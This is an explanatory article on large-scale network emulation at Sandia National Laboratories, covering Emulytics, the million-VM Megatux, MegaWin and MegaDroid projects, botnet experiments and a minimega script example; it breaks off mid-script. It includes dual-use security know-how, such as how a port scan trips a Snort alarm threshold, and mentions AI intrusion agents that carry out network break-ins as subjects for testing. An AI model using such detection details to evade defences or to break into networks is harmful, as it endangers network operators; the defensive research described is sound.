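# Large-Scale Network Emulation at US National Laboratories

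## What network emulation is

Network emulation is a way of studying a computer network by building a working copy of it in software. The copy runs real operating systems and applications in real time, but on virtual hardware, so one cluster of physical servers can emulate many thousands of computers. Researchers use these copies to watch malware spread safely, and network operators use them to test a defence before installing it.

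Much of the large-scale work in the United States has come from Sandia National Laboratories, an engineering laboratory in the federal nuclear weapons complex. Sandia grew out of the wartime effort to build the first atomic bombs, and keeping the nuclear stockpile safe and effective is still a major part of its work. The laboratory's *Sandia Overview 2025* (2026) lists a staff of about 16,300 and operating costs of $5.6 billion for fiscal year 2025. Sandia has its headquarters in Albuquerque, New Mexico, and a second laboratory in Livermore, California. It calls its program of experiments on emulated networks Emulytics.

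### Virtual machines and virtual networks

A virtual machine is a computer implemented in software. It presents a processor, memory, a disk and a network card to the operating system inside it, so Windows or Linux can run on it unaltered. A program called the hypervisor runs the virtual machines, divides the physical server's processor time and memory among them, and stops each from reading the others' data. A container is a lighter alternative that holds an application and its files but uses the core of the physical server's operating system instead of running its own. More containers than virtual machines fit on a server, but a container on a Linux server can represent only a Linux computer. Either one is an emulated host when it represents a single computer in the modelled network.

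Virtual switches connect the hosts. Computers exchange data in small units called packets. A physical switch passes packets between the computers plugged into it, and a virtual switch is a program that does the same for virtual machines. It keeps networks separate by using virtual local area networks, or VLANs. Each packet is tagged with a VLAN number, and the switch delivers it only to machines on that VLAN. Many networks can therefore share the same physical cables, and two emulated hosts on the same VLAN can communicate as if they were on the same local network, even when they run on different physical servers.

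Sandia's open-source tool minimega uses ordinary components from commercial data centres. It runs hosts and routers on KVM, a standard Linux hypervisor, and connects them through Open vSwitch, a standard virtual switch, with VLANs separating the segments (Huang, Wlazlo and colleagues, 2023, *Validating an emulation-based cybersecurity model with a physical testbed*). Each router, which forwards packets between networks, is a virtual machine running routing software.

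### From physical testbed to mathematical model

Emulation is one of several ways to model a network. The definitions below come from *Science and Engineering of Cybersecurity by Uncertainty quantification and Rigorous Experimentation (SECURE)* (Pinar, Tarman and colleagues, 2021), the final report of a Sandia program that applied statistical methods to emulation.

| Kind of model | Hardware | Software | Speed |
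|---|---|---|---|
| Physical testbed | Real, representative of the system under study | Real | Real time |
| Emulation | Virtual machines or containers on a cluster | Real | Real time |
| Simulation | Abstract | Abstract | Can be faster than real time |
| Mathematical model | None | None, only formulas for a quantity of interest | Fast on a desktop computer, at least for small networks |

Realism and cost both fall from the top of the table to the bottom. The working network itself would sit above the first row, but operators permit only the mildest tests on it because any disruption could be serious. *Emulytics™ at Sandia National Laboratories* (Urias, Van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2015) describes physical testbeds as expensive and slow to build, and usually limited to one purpose and a small part of the system. Simulation avoids these problems, but somebody has to write code to represent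 each device, then extend and check that code for each new question.

An emulation needs much less of that writing, because the experimenter installs the real program. Gabert (2018), in *Emulytics at Sandia*, points out that a virtual machine becomes part of a model as soon as someone copies it from a company's live systems. The real program also brings behaviour that nobody thought to put in. In one of Gabert's cases, servers that translate Internet names into addresses were under attack, and the defenders had three countermeasures, one of which was to stop the servers from logging queries. In an emulation of a growing attack, performance was significantly worse with logging off. A modeller working from equations would have had little reason to include that effect.

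The drawback of emulation is that it runs in real time, so an attack that lasts an hour takes an hour to emulate and occupies a cluster throughout. *Uncertainty Quantification in Cyber Emulation* (Swiler, Geraci and colleagues, 2019) reports that, for a small experiment with web traffic, a simulation used 1.6 percent of the resources that the emulation used. The comparison somewhat favors the simulation, because it handled 10 requests and the emulation handled 100.

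A small example shows what each kind of model is good for. *Cyber Threat Modeling & Validation* (Vugrin, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical intruder who has taken over a workstation in a power company's control centre and wants to find vulnerable devices in the substations. The intruder runs Nmap, a common scanning program, which tries to open a connection to each device on a particular port, a numbered entrance for network traffic. A device with an open port accepts, one with a closed port sends back a refusal called a reset, and one behind a firewall sends nothing. The defender runs Snort, an intrusion detection program, which raises an alarm when it counts five or more resets within 60 seconds. Of the network's 24 devices, 4 have the port open, 8 have it closed and 12 are behind firewalls. Would the scan set off the alarm?

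In a mathematical model this is a matter of counting. Suppose the scan reaches 12 of the 24 devices, in random order, within one 60-second window. The alarm sounds if at least five of those 12 have closed ports, and the chance of that is

P = Σ C(8, k) · C(16, 12 − k) / C(24, 12), summed over k = 5 to 8, ≈ 0.33

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A slow scan that reaches only four devices in the window can never trigger the alarm, and a fast one that reaches all 24 always will. The model that Vugrin and colleagues built is more elaborate. It follows a branching tree of possible scans, with a 10 percent chance that a probe times out and needs repeating, and gives the probability of detection at each moment. Such a calculation can cover many scanning speeds cheaply, but it assumes that Nmap and Snort behave as the formulas have it, and the tree grows with the number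 of devices.

A simulation follows individual packets, so it can show how delays and losses change the count. Pinar and colleagues describe one built in ns-3, a widely used network simulator, with an imitation of Nmap written for the purpose. It represents firewalled devices as unused addresses. This is good enough for counting resets, but the simulation reproduces a quirk of the real Nmap or Snort only if the programmer included it.

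Emulation runs both programs as they are, so it can show whether this version of Snort, with these settings, raises the alarm. Vugrin and colleagues ran their emulation 1,000 times to check the mathematical model. But an emulation doesn't show whether industrial devices would reply as virtual machines do. These devices have limited processing power, and a slow reply could change the timing on which the alarm depends. To find out, Huang and colleagues scanned real controllers and protective relays. They had only a handful, so they had to use emulated ones for the rest of the network.

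### Scale, fidelity and validation

In this field, scale means the number of emulated hosts. Fidelity means how closely an emulated network matches the real one in the respects that matter to a given question, so the same model can have high fidelity for one question and low fidelity for another. For the port scan, the replies to connection requests must be right, but the picture on the operator's screen need not be. It is often hard to tell beforehand which details matter. Gabert writes that the assumptions behind each emulated device include the operating system version, every setting of every service, the hardware and the users' habits, and warns that changing a single bit can alter the outcome.

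Oversubscription, which means giving the emulated hosts more processor time, memory or bandwidth in total than the physical servers have, increases scale but can reduce fidelity. Most office computers are idle most of the time, so a server with 32 processor cores may be able to run 200 virtual machines without trouble. But when many of them become busy at once, they have to queue. This does little harm in a simulation, because the simulated clock pauses until the computer catches up, but the clock in an emulation keeps running. If the virtual machine running Snort misses its turn on the processor, Snort may drop packets and fail to raise an alert, for a reason that doesn't exist in the real network.

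Checking for this is part of verification, which establishes that an emulation runs as its designers intended. The term comes from computational physics, where it covers the correctness of the software and the accuracy with which it solves a set of equations. An emulation has no governing equations to solve, so Pinar and colleagues add a check that the physical servers had enough resources for the experiment. Validation tests whether the emulation is accurate enough for the question at hand, which requires comparing it with a real system or a better model. An emulation can pass verification and still fail validation because the real devices behave differently.

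Both kinds of check need replicates, which are repeats of an experiment with the same settings. Two runs of an emulation seldom match exactly, because small differences in timing change the order of events, so a single run in which the alarm doesn't go off is weak evidence. With a thousand runs, researchers can estimate how often the alarm goes off and how uncertain that estimate is.

Practice has lagged behind these definitions. In 2015 Urias and colleagues called validation and verification a major challenge. They reused models that had held up in similar settings and compared early results with operational systems, but described this approach as limited. In 2023 Huang and colleagues wrote that very few studies had compared an emulated industrial control network with the physical one.

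### How a weapons laboratory came to emulate networks

Universities had built shared testbeds before Sandia began working on network emulation. The best known was Emulab, at the University of Utah, where researchers could run real software on real machines joined by an adjustable network. DETER, led from the University of Southern California, used Emulab's software for security experiments. The cautious approach gives every modelled computer its own physical machine, which is costly and keeps experiments small. *Large-scale Virtualization in the Emulab Network Testbed* (Hibler, Ricci and colleagues, 2008) describes how virtualization relaxed that rule, letting Emulab host networks more than ten times larger than its hardware, and upwards of a thousand virtual nodes, provided the applications needed only modest resources.

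A thousand was still far short of the size of the botnets Sandia wanted to study, which are large sets of hijacked computers under one operator's control. The largest botnet listed in *MEGATUX*, a 2010 Sandia poster by Minnich, Armstrong and colleagues, had compromised 3.6 million machines in the United States alone. The Sandia group wanted an isolated Internet of a million nodes or more, where they could watch a botnet operate instead of taking its code apart by hand. *Researchers Boot Million Linux Kernels to Help Botnet Research* (Prince, 2009) reported that the group was running over a million virtual machines by August 2009.

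The word Emulytics dates from the same months. It appears in the title of *Emulytics* (2009), a talk on emulating botnets that Sandia's Livermore site proposed for that November's Supercomputing conference. Urias and colleagues derive it from "emulative network computing" and "analytics" and credit Armstrong and Rinaldi's *Emulytics* (2010). Fritz (2017), in *Emulytics and IoT at Sandia*, traces the program to a meeting of Sandia's supercomputing and cybersecurity groups, and to the older military modelling practice of mixing real, emulated and simulated equipment in one exercise.

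The supercomputing side's first contribution was scale. In a 2012 note, Kroeger put Sandia's technology at 100 to 1,000 times the scale of Emulab or DETER, with up to 200 Windows or 1,000 Linux virtual machines on each physical processor. Kroeger estimated that the system needed another year and about $1 million before it would be useful for network security experiments. Data collection and analysis were among the unfinished parts.

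Sandia's main business had also convinced it that computer experiments can support grave decisions. The United States has had a moratorium on nuclear explosive tests since 1992. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), an audit for Congress, explains that the weapons laboratories instead assess the stockpile with computer models, which they check against data from old underground tests and from new experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. This approach inspired Pinar and colleagues. They argue that trials on live networks are costly and disruptive, and so yield too little evidence to settle questions such as how best to defend a power grid, but that emulation might supply the rest.

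The analogy is better as a statement of ambition than as an argument that the method will work. Weapons codes solve known physical equations and can be checked against decades of test data. Pinar and colleagues acknowledge that computer networks have no such equations. A network's behaviour can also change abruptly when one setting changes. However, network researchers can build a small physical network and attack it as often as they like, while weapons researchers cannot test warheads this way.

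The same reasoning now applies to AI intrusion agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out the steps of a network break-in with little or no human help. Measuring how often an agent succeeds takes many trials, each a complete attempt on a freshly reset network. Could tools that Sandia built for botnets and power grids host these trials at large scale, with enough fidelity for the results to hold on real networks?

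## Megatux and MegaDroid: up to a million virtual machines

Sandia's largest emulations grew out of a way to test software on a laptop. In 2007 Ron Minnich, Don Rudish and their colleagues at the Livermore site were writing programs to manage supercomputers, which are clusters of hundreds or thousands of servers. To test these programs without using time on a real cluster, they fitted 100 small Linux virtual machines onto an IBM laptop, which could start them all in 30 seconds. A supercomputer could clearly hold far more, and they thought a botnet would be a useful first thing to run on one. They called the project Megatux, after Tux, the Linux penguin.

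The table below shows how the runs grew. Most of the counts come from *Ten Million and One Penguins* (Minnich and Rudish, 2010). Thunderbird's come from *Approaches for Scalable Modeling and Emulation of Cyber Systems* (Mayo, Minnich and colleagues, 2009). The Talon figures come from a conference talk, *Experiences booting one million virtual machines (and a few tools we developed)* (Minnich, Rudish and colleagues, 2010), and the Jaguar figures from an unfinished draft, *Combining HPC and Virtual Machines to understand Internet-scale phenomena* (Minnich, Rudish and colleagues, 2011).

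| Computer | Year | Physical servers | Virtual machines | Per server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM laptop | 2007 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Small cluster | by 2008 | 70 | 5,000 | about 70 |
| Talon | 2008 | 128 | 50,000 | about 390 |
| Thunderbird (Sandia) | 2009 | 4,480 | 1,120,000 | 250 |
| Hyperion (Lawrence Livermore) | by 2010 | 985 | 1,008,640 | 1,024 |
| Jaguar (Oak Ridge) | by 2011 | 7,816 | 4.5 million | about 575 |

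The team released a toy worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, on the 5,000 machines and watched it spread. They modelled it on the Morris worm, which disrupted the early Internet in the late 1980s. The Thunderbird run used the entire cluster in late June 2009, according to Route Fifty's *Sandia supercomputer boots a million virtual machines* (2009). Each virtual machine had 25 MB of memory and a version of Linux cut to less than 10 MB, but could still act as a mail server, a web server or a router. LinuxInsider put the direct costs at about $100,000. Minnich (2010), in slides also titled *Ten Million and One Penguins*, summed up the experience as "Success once, failure once".

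The sources differ on some of these numbers. Mayo and colleagues give the small cluster 80 servers instead of 70. They give Thunderbird 4,480, as does Sandia's announcement, *Sandia computer scientists successfully boot one million Linux kernels as virtual machines*. Minnich and Rudish give 4,660 in their abstract and 4,600 in the text, the conference talk gives 4,460, and Floren (2012), in the slides *MegaTux*, gives 4,400. At 250 virtual machines per server, all of these Thunderbird counts come to more than a million. The announcement also put the previous record at 20,000 virtual machines, which is hard to reconcile with the 50,000 on Talon.

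The disagreement over Hyperion matters more. One version of the abstract of *Ten Million and One Penguins* gives a million virtual machines for both clusters, but in the version on Sandia's website, Minnich and Rudish give only 550,000 for Hyperion. The paper includes a configuration file for 1,008,640 machines but doesn't report how many responded after starting, so 550,000 is the safer figure for Hyperion.

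### What broke at a million machines

The usual software for running supercomputers was designed for a few thousand reliable servers, each with its own entry in a file. Minnich and Rudish found one program with a built-in limit called UNLIMITED, which was set to 600,000 with a comment that no one would ever have a cluster that large.

Thunderbird's network switch stalled early on because a million hardware addresses overflowed its address table. Every network card, real or virtual, has a hardware address, and a switch records each address it sees and the cable that leads to it. The team solved the problem by hiding the virtual machines from the switch. They gave each physical server its own block of Internet addresses and made the server a router for the virtual machines inside it. A packet for a virtual machine on another server went first to that server, which delivered it. Every server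 needed about 4,600 fixed routes, one for each block, but the switch now had to store only the servers' own addresses.

It also saved memory on the virtual machines. On one shared local network, each machine might have needed a table of every other machine's address. Minnich and colleagues estimated that such a table would take at least 100 MB for ten million machines, so a table for a million would take about 10 MB, a large part of each machine's 25 MB of memory.

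The arrangement made the emulation somewhat less realistic. Traffic on the real Internet crosses many networks under different owners, whereas any two virtual machines on Thunderbird were at most two routers apart. *Large-scale Botnet Analysis on a Budget*, which the team (Minnich, Sweeney and colleagues) wrote in 2011, still listed the ability to copy the layout of a known network as future work.

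Configuration files were the next obstacle. Rudish told Route Fifty that a virtual machine started in a fraction of a second, and that the bottleneck was reading a configuration file a million lines long. A list of the names and addresses of a million machines takes more than 50 MB, and on Hyperion each virtual machine had only 30 MB of memory. So the team wrote VMatic, a tool that replaces the lists with rules. Its configuration file for Hyperion is about a page long. It specifies the physical servers, the number of virtual machines on each, the memory for each machine and the first address to use. Each server then works out its own hardware addresses, network addresses and routes as it starts. For example, if server *s* is always assigned address block *s*, any other server can calculate where that block is without looking it up. Each server also handles name lookups for its own virtual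 machines.

Since all the servers do this at once, adding more adds little time. Minnich and colleagues describe the change as one from "configure, then boot" to "boot, then configure", and report that the 4.5 million machines on Jaguar started in 18 minutes. However, the method needs servers with regular names. Hyperion's numbering followed rack positions and had gaps, so the file still had to list the ranges.

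Starting programs on a million running virtual machines was harder. The team's existing launcher, XCPU, kept a separate entry for every machine and every program, so ten million machines would require a list ten million lines long. XCPU failed on Thunderbird. As a workaround, the team used a standard tool to start a script on each physical server, and the script started programs in that server's virtual machines. They then designed a replacement for XCPU, called xproc, that passes commands down a tree.

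One server is the root of the tree, and the others report to it as they start. The first √*N* of the *N* servers to report become second-level masters, and the root assigns each later server to one of these masters in rotation. With Hyperion's 985 servers, the root would deal with about 31 masters, and each master with about 31 further servers. Every server controls its own 1,024 virtual machines. Output returns by the same route, so no computer has to communicate with a million others. If a master fails, its servers report to the root again and get a new one. The root keeps no record of which servers report to which master, because any such record would need repair after a failure.

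This was still partly a plan at the time of the conference talk, when people assigned the roles in advance because the team had run out of time. A later version, gproc, copied a one-gigabyte file to all 520 servers in a smaller cluster about ten times faster than a standard copying program.

The team had no clever remedy for hardware failures, but it could write tools that keep working when some of the machines are missing. Thunderbird's management system gave administrators a text console on each server, but the connection was unreliable and ran at only 1,200 baud, or roughly 120 characters a second. When something went wrong, somebody had to press the reset buttons by hand, on one occasion 512 of them. The cluster also had a fast InfiniBand network, which the team did not use because it could not handle frequent restarts.

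Monitoring failed in an early run, when each of 50,000 virtual machines sent a small status message to one collector, which wrote them all to a network drive. This "destroyed network and server", as Minnich and colleagues put it. The team wanted to collect one sample a second from each of ten million machines, or about 1.3 gigabytes a second at 128 bytes a sample. Their monitoring tool, Pushmon, sends data up a tree like xproc's and combines it on the way. Each server gathers the reports from its own virtual machines and can send on a single total in place of a thousand status lines.

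Combining data reduces the load on the network, but collecting it inside the virtual machines still uses processor time and memory that the experiment needs. In 2011 Minnich and colleagues wrote that this limited how much they could learn from each machine. They were considering alternatives, including pausing the whole emulation to take snapshots and recording data only when it differed from what they expected.

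### Memory, processor time and the choice of Lguest

Memory was the main limit on how many virtual machines a server could hold, and it led the team to choose Lguest, a small hypervisor from IBM, after also trying Xen and KVM. Xen needed a great deal of supporting software and was fragile outside a full Linux desktop. KVM, which minimega uses today, uses virtualization features in newer processors, and the team expected it to do best on any server that had them. Lguest needs no such features, yet it did better even on newer servers.

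Lguest was chosen over KVM because KVM relies on QEMU, a companion program that imitates disks, network cards and other devices. Every KVM virtual machine needs its own copy of QEMU, which takes at least 8 MB of memory. An entire Lguest machine, including its operating system and support software, took 12 MB. For 1,024 machines, Lguest needs about 12 GB in total, while KVM would need at least 8 GB for QEMU, before counting the operating systems. The conference talk reported that 500 Lguest machines started in 180 seconds, while 500 KVM machines took more than 1,200. Minnich and Rudish found a much smaller gap on newer servers, where they started 1,000 Lguest machines in under a minute and 1,000 KVM machines in under two.

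Lguest still had serious weaknesses. It ran only 32-bit software and only operating systems adapted to it, which ruled out Windows. It was slow at reading and writing data. Its virtual machines also sometimes crashed for no apparent reason, though according to the talk this didn't matter.

For a botnet, that is reasonable. By the team's figures, real botnets replace at least 11 percent of their members every week, so a few missing machines matter little. Even a failure rate of one in 100,000, the example in Floren's slides, leaves ten machines missing from a million. But an experiment may depend on one particular machine, such as the server with the file an intruder wants, and an unexplained failure of that machine can spoil the run.

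Processor time was even scarcer than memory. Minnich and Rudish say they overcommitted the processors by a factor of 1,000. This worked because the virtual machines did almost nothing. An ordinary operating system wakes many times a second to check for work. At 100 times a second, a thousand virtual machines would wake a server 100,000 times a second for no purpose. The team therefore used a "tickless" version of Linux, which sleeps until it has a task. A server could then hold more than a thousand virtual machines and still be close to 100 percent idle.

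A busy workload removes that advantage. At a factor of 1,000, each virtual machine's fair share of the processor is 3.6 seconds per hour. If every machine started a job at once that took one second on a real computer, the last would finish after about 17 minutes. Programs elsewhere on the network would time out before then and treat working machines as failed. Sandia's SECURE program later measured such effects at much lower levels of overload.

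The factor of 1,000 probably overstates the problem, since it counts virtual machines per server and a server has several processor cores. The 2011 draft gives "several hundred" instead. Even so, the team could only run software that is idle nearly all the time, as many bots are while they wait for commands. A server could hold far fewer virtual machines that scan a network, compile a program or unpack large files.

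### MegaWin: the same for Windows

Most of the malware that interested Sandia ran on Windows. A second Livermore group had spent three years studying bots on one to 40 computers, and in 2010 Sandia Lab News reported the group's proposal to start a million Windows machines. The proposal led to the MegaWin project.

It ran on a new cluster called KANE, which the team built from 520 ordinary desktop computers. Each cost about $900 and had a four-core Intel processor and 12 GB of memory, and the whole cluster cost less than $500,000. KANE had no connection to the Internet, and a single computer, named "cesspool", stood between it and the rest of the laboratory. The desktops ran entirely from memory, without disks, so turning off the power erased any malware. A desktop was ready again about two minutes after a restart.

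Windows was much harder to shrink than Linux, because the team could neither change its code nor run it on Lguest. They used KVM and a version of Windows 7 meant for embedded devices, with a simpler desktop. This reduced Windows to a one-gigabyte disk image, which all the virtual machines on a server could share, and 512 MB of memory per machine. They started each machine from a snapshot taken when Windows had almost finished booting, then gave it its own name and network settings. This cut the start-up time from about two minutes to a few seconds.

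A server with 12 GB of memory could still hold only about five such machines. The largest gain came from KSM, a Linux feature that searches memory for identical blocks and keeps one copy of each, because copies of Windows have a great deal in common. But KSM searched more slowly than new machines filled the memory, so the team changed it to search only the machines they had just started. They launched ten, waited for KSM to merge their memory, then launched ten more. This let them fit 200 Windows machines, with a nominal total of 100 GB of memory, into 12 GB.

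The saving lasts only while the machines stay alike, because a machine that changes a shared block needs a private copy. Twelve gigabytes divided among 200 machines is about 60 MB each, so the server runs out of memory once each machine has changed that much, and in practice sooner. Linux then starts killing programs to free memory. Floren lists control of this mechanism among the features of the team's launcher, so it was evidently a practical worry. Like the shortage of processor time, the memory limit means that MegaWin can reach this density only with machines that do little.

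At 200 per server, KANE could in principle hold 104,000 Windows machines. The largest totals the team reported were 62,000 in 2011 and "over 65,000" in 2012.

They also tried Wine, a program that lets Windows software run on Linux. It needs no Windows licences and can run on the much smaller Linux machines. But Wine is a separate program that imitates Windows, so a worm that exploits a flaw in Microsoft's code may not work on it. Minnich and colleagues considered Wine good enough for bots that had already infected their hosts.

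### MegaDroid: 300,000 emulated phones

In October 2012 Sandia announced that KANE was running 300,000 virtual Android phones, or nearly 580 per server. According to *Sandia builds self-contained, Android-based network to study cyber disruptions*, the aim of MegaDroid was to study large networks of smartphones and make them more reliable and secure. Android consists of some 14 million lines of code on top of Linux, and the team argued that nobody could find every possible interaction among so many devices by reading the code. The project took a year and needed no new hardware, and Android turned out to suit KSM well.

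Much of a phone's behaviour, unlike a desktop computer's, depends on where it is, so an emulated phone that never moves and has no signal is a poor model of a real one. David Fritz and John Floren therefore wrote a fake GPS receiver for the virtual phones. It took in simulated walks through a city, based on street maps, which were indistinguishable to the Android software from real location data. In the transcript of a Sandia video, Tech Briefs' *MegaDroid to Help Secure Handheld Devices*, one of the researchers says that a user who opened the map application would see the phone's icon move along the streets.

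Fritz told Threatpost, for *Sandia Labs MegaDroid Project Builds Out Massive Android Test Platform* (2012), that a realistic environment required accelerometers, radio and other sensors as well as location. In slides from the same year, Floren added nearby Wi-Fi networks and cell towers, and noted that only some of the listed inputs were working. The missing inputs matter for a scenario the researchers described, in which a phone catches an infection from a library's free Wi-Fi and passes it to the phones of people its owner walks past. To emulate that, the software has to track which phones are within radio range of each other at each moment.

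The announcement and press interviews describe what MegaDroid could do and what Sandia hoped to use it for, including studies of data leaks for government agencies, but they report no experiment with phone malware. The clearest practical result was the set of software tools. Fritz told GCN, a government technology magazine, that the tools could start a network in about ten minutes on anything from one workstation to hundreds of servers, and that Sandia intended to release them. Fritz and Floren went on to develop the tools' successor, minimega, whose January 2016 release added emulated GPS and other sensors for Android.

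Other research on Android malware was less ambitious. *Andlantis* (2014) describes a system that runs more than 3,000 apps an hour on emulated phones and records what each app does. Its developers ran 1,261 malware samples through it, which required many phones but not a simulated city in which they could interact.

### What the team learned about botnets

Researchers argued for emulating a million machines on the grounds that large botnets behave in ways that small ones don't. Mayo and colleagues made a theoretical argument, treating a botnet as an array of simple automata, each following its own rules. They cited results by Turing, Rice and Gödel to argue that nobody can decide in advance what an infinite array of this kind will do, so the only way to find out is to run it. Minnich gave a more practical reason. Many botnets gave each member a random 128-bit number and linked members whose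 numbers were close. Minnich argued that such a network breaks into fragments if it has too few members, and that preventing this takes at least 50,000 machines.

The theoretical argument is weaker than it looks. The theorems rule out a general method that works for every such system, and they concern systems without a size limit. They don't imply that a particular botnet acts differently with a million members than with 10,000. To show that, the team would have had to run the same botnet at several sizes, and their papers describe no such comparison. Minnich's argument at least gives a testable number, 50,000, but that is well short of a million.

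In August 2009, Sandia planned to have Thunderbird periodically run a million virtual machines, all with botnet software, starting that October, according to Route Fifty's *Sandia to boot behemoth botnet* (2009). The team's later papers and talks describe two smaller experiments.

The first, in November 2009, used a botnet the team had made and named Sandbot, after a mathematical model of a sandpile. In the model, sand falls at random on a grid of squares. When a square holds too much, it spills onto its four neighbours, which may then spill too. Sandbot replaced the squares with 8,100 virtual machines. Each kept a counter that went up at random moments and whenever a neighbour sent it a message. When the counter reached a set threshold, the machine sent messages to its own four neighbours. This produced bursts of traffic of every size, most of them small, though a few spread across the entire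 grid. Minnich's slides suggest that such patterns could help defenders detect real malware.

Sandbot's result seems inevitable, because the team programmed the bots with the rule of the sandpile model, which physicists had known since 1987 to produce avalanches of all sizes. At most, the experiment showed that the effect still occurs with the small delays of real network software. According to the slides, real botnets don't have a grid structure, and the delays between virtual machines in one cluster were not those of the Internet. The slides also give 1,000 to 10,000 as the number of machines needed to see the effect.

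In the second experiment, in 2011, the team ran Virut, a botnet they had captured in the wild, on 62,000 Windows machines. The bots connected to the chat channel that Virut's operators use to give orders, and they carried out the commands the researchers sent. Running so many copies of live malware in a closed network was an achievement, but the bots did only what a single one would have done. Minnich and colleagues report no measurements of how quickly commands spread, how the control server performed with 62,000 clients, or how an attack by that many machines affects a network.

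A smaller experiment elsewhere had found more. In 2010 Calvet, Davis and colleagues emulated the Waledac botnet with 3,000 bots on 98 servers. According to Minnich and colleagues, Calvet's group discovered a bottleneck in the traffic between the bots and their controllers. This probably explained why Waledac's operator gave all the bots the same encryption keys and left commands unsigned, choices that analysts had taken for mistakes. Calvet's group said they would have missed this without running thousands of bots together. The experiment is good evidence for emulating whole botnets, but at 3,000 machines it does little to support the claim that researchers need hundreds of thousands.

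Part of the difficulty was getting malware to run normally. The team had hoped to avoid taking botnet code apart, but they often had to do so to make it run at all. Some malware, such as the Storm worm, checks whether it is inside a virtual machine and changes its behaviour if so. Spybot had a deliberately malformed file header, which Windows XP accepted but Wine rejected. The team had to remove the protection by hand before Spybot would run, and Minnich and colleagues admit that doing this for every sample would be too slow. Each such change also makes it less certain that the botnet in the laboratory behaves like the one on the internet.

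The original three-year plan reserved its last year for emulating real attacks at a scale of ten million machines. In 2012, Kroeger reported that nobody had tested the technology thoroughly and that it could not yet reliably pause and restart an experiment. It had users, but Kroeger's example of their research was file storage.

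## minimega: building an emulated network

By 2012 the Livermore group had one tool to configure virtual machines, another to start programs on them and a third to collect their status. David Fritz and John Floren's minimega does all three jobs in a single program. It also lets the experimenter choose the network's layout, which the Megatux tools could not do.

Sandia National Laboratories' slide deck *minimega* (2016) explains why the developers wrote new software instead of adopting OpenStack, a common open-source system for running a private cloud. They found OpenStack slow and hard to modify, and they disliked long configuration files. The first version of minimega, in 2012, was a simple manager for KVM virtual machines. The developers added virtual networks and remote control of the machines in 2013, Android in 2014, and Linux containers in 2015. The software record for Fritz's *minimega*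 (2013) dates the open-source release to 26 August 2013.

### One program on every server

The program is a single file with no database or configuration files, though it relies on standard Linux software such as Open vSwitch. Every physical server runs its own copy. On a cluster of 14 servers, the experimenter starts the first copy by hand and types a `deploy` command, which sends the program to the other 13 and starts it there.

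Sandia National Laboratories' *minimega Quickstart* describes how the copies then find one another. The experimenter chooses a minimum number of connections for each server, say two. If a server has fewer than two connections, it broadcasts a request on the local network, and every copy that receives the request tries to connect, even if it already has enough connections. The server repeats the request at growing intervals until it has two connections, and starts again if it loses one. The resulting mesh has no central server. Unlike Megatux's xproc, minimega accepts commands on any server and passes them from neighbour to neighbour by the shortest route.

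minimega starts each virtual machine by running a copy of QEMU, which emulates the machine's devices, while KVM runs the guest operating system directly on the physical processor. By default, each virtual machine gets one processor, 2,048 MB of memory and an emulated version of a common Intel network card. The choice of card can change how data is split into packets. A container needs only a directory of Linux files. Virtual machines and containers both start paused, so the experimenter can set up the whole network before any of it runs.

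Each virtual network card connects to a tap, a software port on the physical server, and minimega plugs the tap into Open vSwitch. When a packet has to reach another server, Open vSwitch adds the VLAN tag, the physical switch carries the packet across, and the receiving server removes the tag before the packet reaches the guest.

This design exposes every virtual machine's hardware address to the physical switch, so a large emulation needs a switch with bigger address tables than Thunderbird's. The alternative is to tunnel packets between servers, which hides the addresses, but Sandia National Laboratories estimated that this reduces performance by about 30 percent.

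### A client, a router and a server

An experimenter usually describes a network to minimega in a script, a list of commands that the program carries out in order. The first lesson in Sandia National Laboratories' *Training Modules* joins two computers through a router. The script below, saved as `ping.mm`, builds a similar network and sends test packets across it. It begins with the two computers:

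```
vm config kernel linux.kernel
vm config initrd linux.initrd
vm config memory 512
vm config net office
vm launch kvm client
vm config net machine_room
vm launch kvm server
```

The first two lines specify a Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and a small file system that loads into memory, so these machines need no disk. The third sets the memory to 512 MB. The fourth puts the machine on a network called `office`, and minimega picks an unused VLAN number for it. The fifth launches the machine under the name `client`. Settings carry over from one machine to the next, so the server needs only a different network and a name.

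The router comes next:

```
vm config kernel minirouter.kernel
vm config initrd minirouter.initrd
vm config net office machine_room
vm launch kvm gateway
vm start gateway
shell sleep 10
router gateway interface 0 10.1.0.1/24
router gateway interface 1 10.2.0.1/24
router gateway dhcp 10.1.0.0 range 10.1.0.2 10.1.0.2
router gateway dhcp 10.2.0.0 range 10.2.0.2 10.2.0.2
router gateway route ospf 0 0
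router gateway route ospf 0 1
router gateway commit
```

This is a third virtual machine, whose image contains minirouter, Sandia's routing software. Its `net` line lists both networks, so it gets two network cards, numbered 0 and 1. The script starts it and waits ten seconds. The two `interface` lines give the cards their addresses, and "/24" means all addresses on one network share their first three numbers. The `dhcp` lines make the router assign addresses to computers that request them. Each range holds a single address, so the client always gets 10.1.0.2 and the server 10.2.0.2.

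The `ospf` lines turn on a protocol that routers use to exchange information about which networks they can reach. A single router doesn't need them, but a larger network would. The settings take effect only when the last line, `commit`, sends them to the router. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Module 30.5*, minirouter also handles BGP, the protocol that links networks under different owners on the Internet. Experimenters can use it to build long routes across many owners' networks, which Thunderbird lacked.

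The rest of the script runs the test:

```
shell sleep 10
vm start all
shell sleep 20
qos add client 0 delay 100ms
cc filter name=client
cc exec ping -c 10 10.2.0.2
shell sleep 15
cc responses all
```

The script pauses while the router applies its settings, then starts the other two machines and gives them 20 seconds to boot and obtain addresses. The `qos` line adds a 100-millisecond delay at the client's network card. The `filter` line limits the commands after it to the client, and the `exec` line makes the client send ten test packets to the server and time the replies. The last two lines wait for the test to finish, then print its output.

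minimega creates the delay with tc, the Linux traffic control tool, and can also limit a link's speed or drop packets at random. Sandia National Laboratories' *minimega API*, the command reference, notes that such a setting affects only the packets a machine receives. In this test only the replies are delayed, so the client should measure round trips of slightly over 100 milliseconds. An experimenter who wants the delay in both directions has to add it at the server too.

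A speed limit also can't be combined with delay or loss at the same card, so emulating a satellite link, which has both a low speed and a long delay, takes two cards. Packets from the server enter the gateway and then the client, so the experimenter can limit the speed at the gateway's card 1 and add the delay at the client. Traffic in the other direction needs a speed limit at the gateway's card 0 and a delay at the server.

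These settings are easy to get wrong. The training script sets a loss of 0.5, described as dropping half the packets, but the command reference treats the number as a percentage, so the real loss would be one packet in 200. Because the network would still run and look normal, verification has to catch errors like this.

### Several copies of one network

Nothing in the script refers to a particular server or VLAN number, so the same file can build the network again and again:

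```
namespace copy1
read ping.mm
namespace copy2
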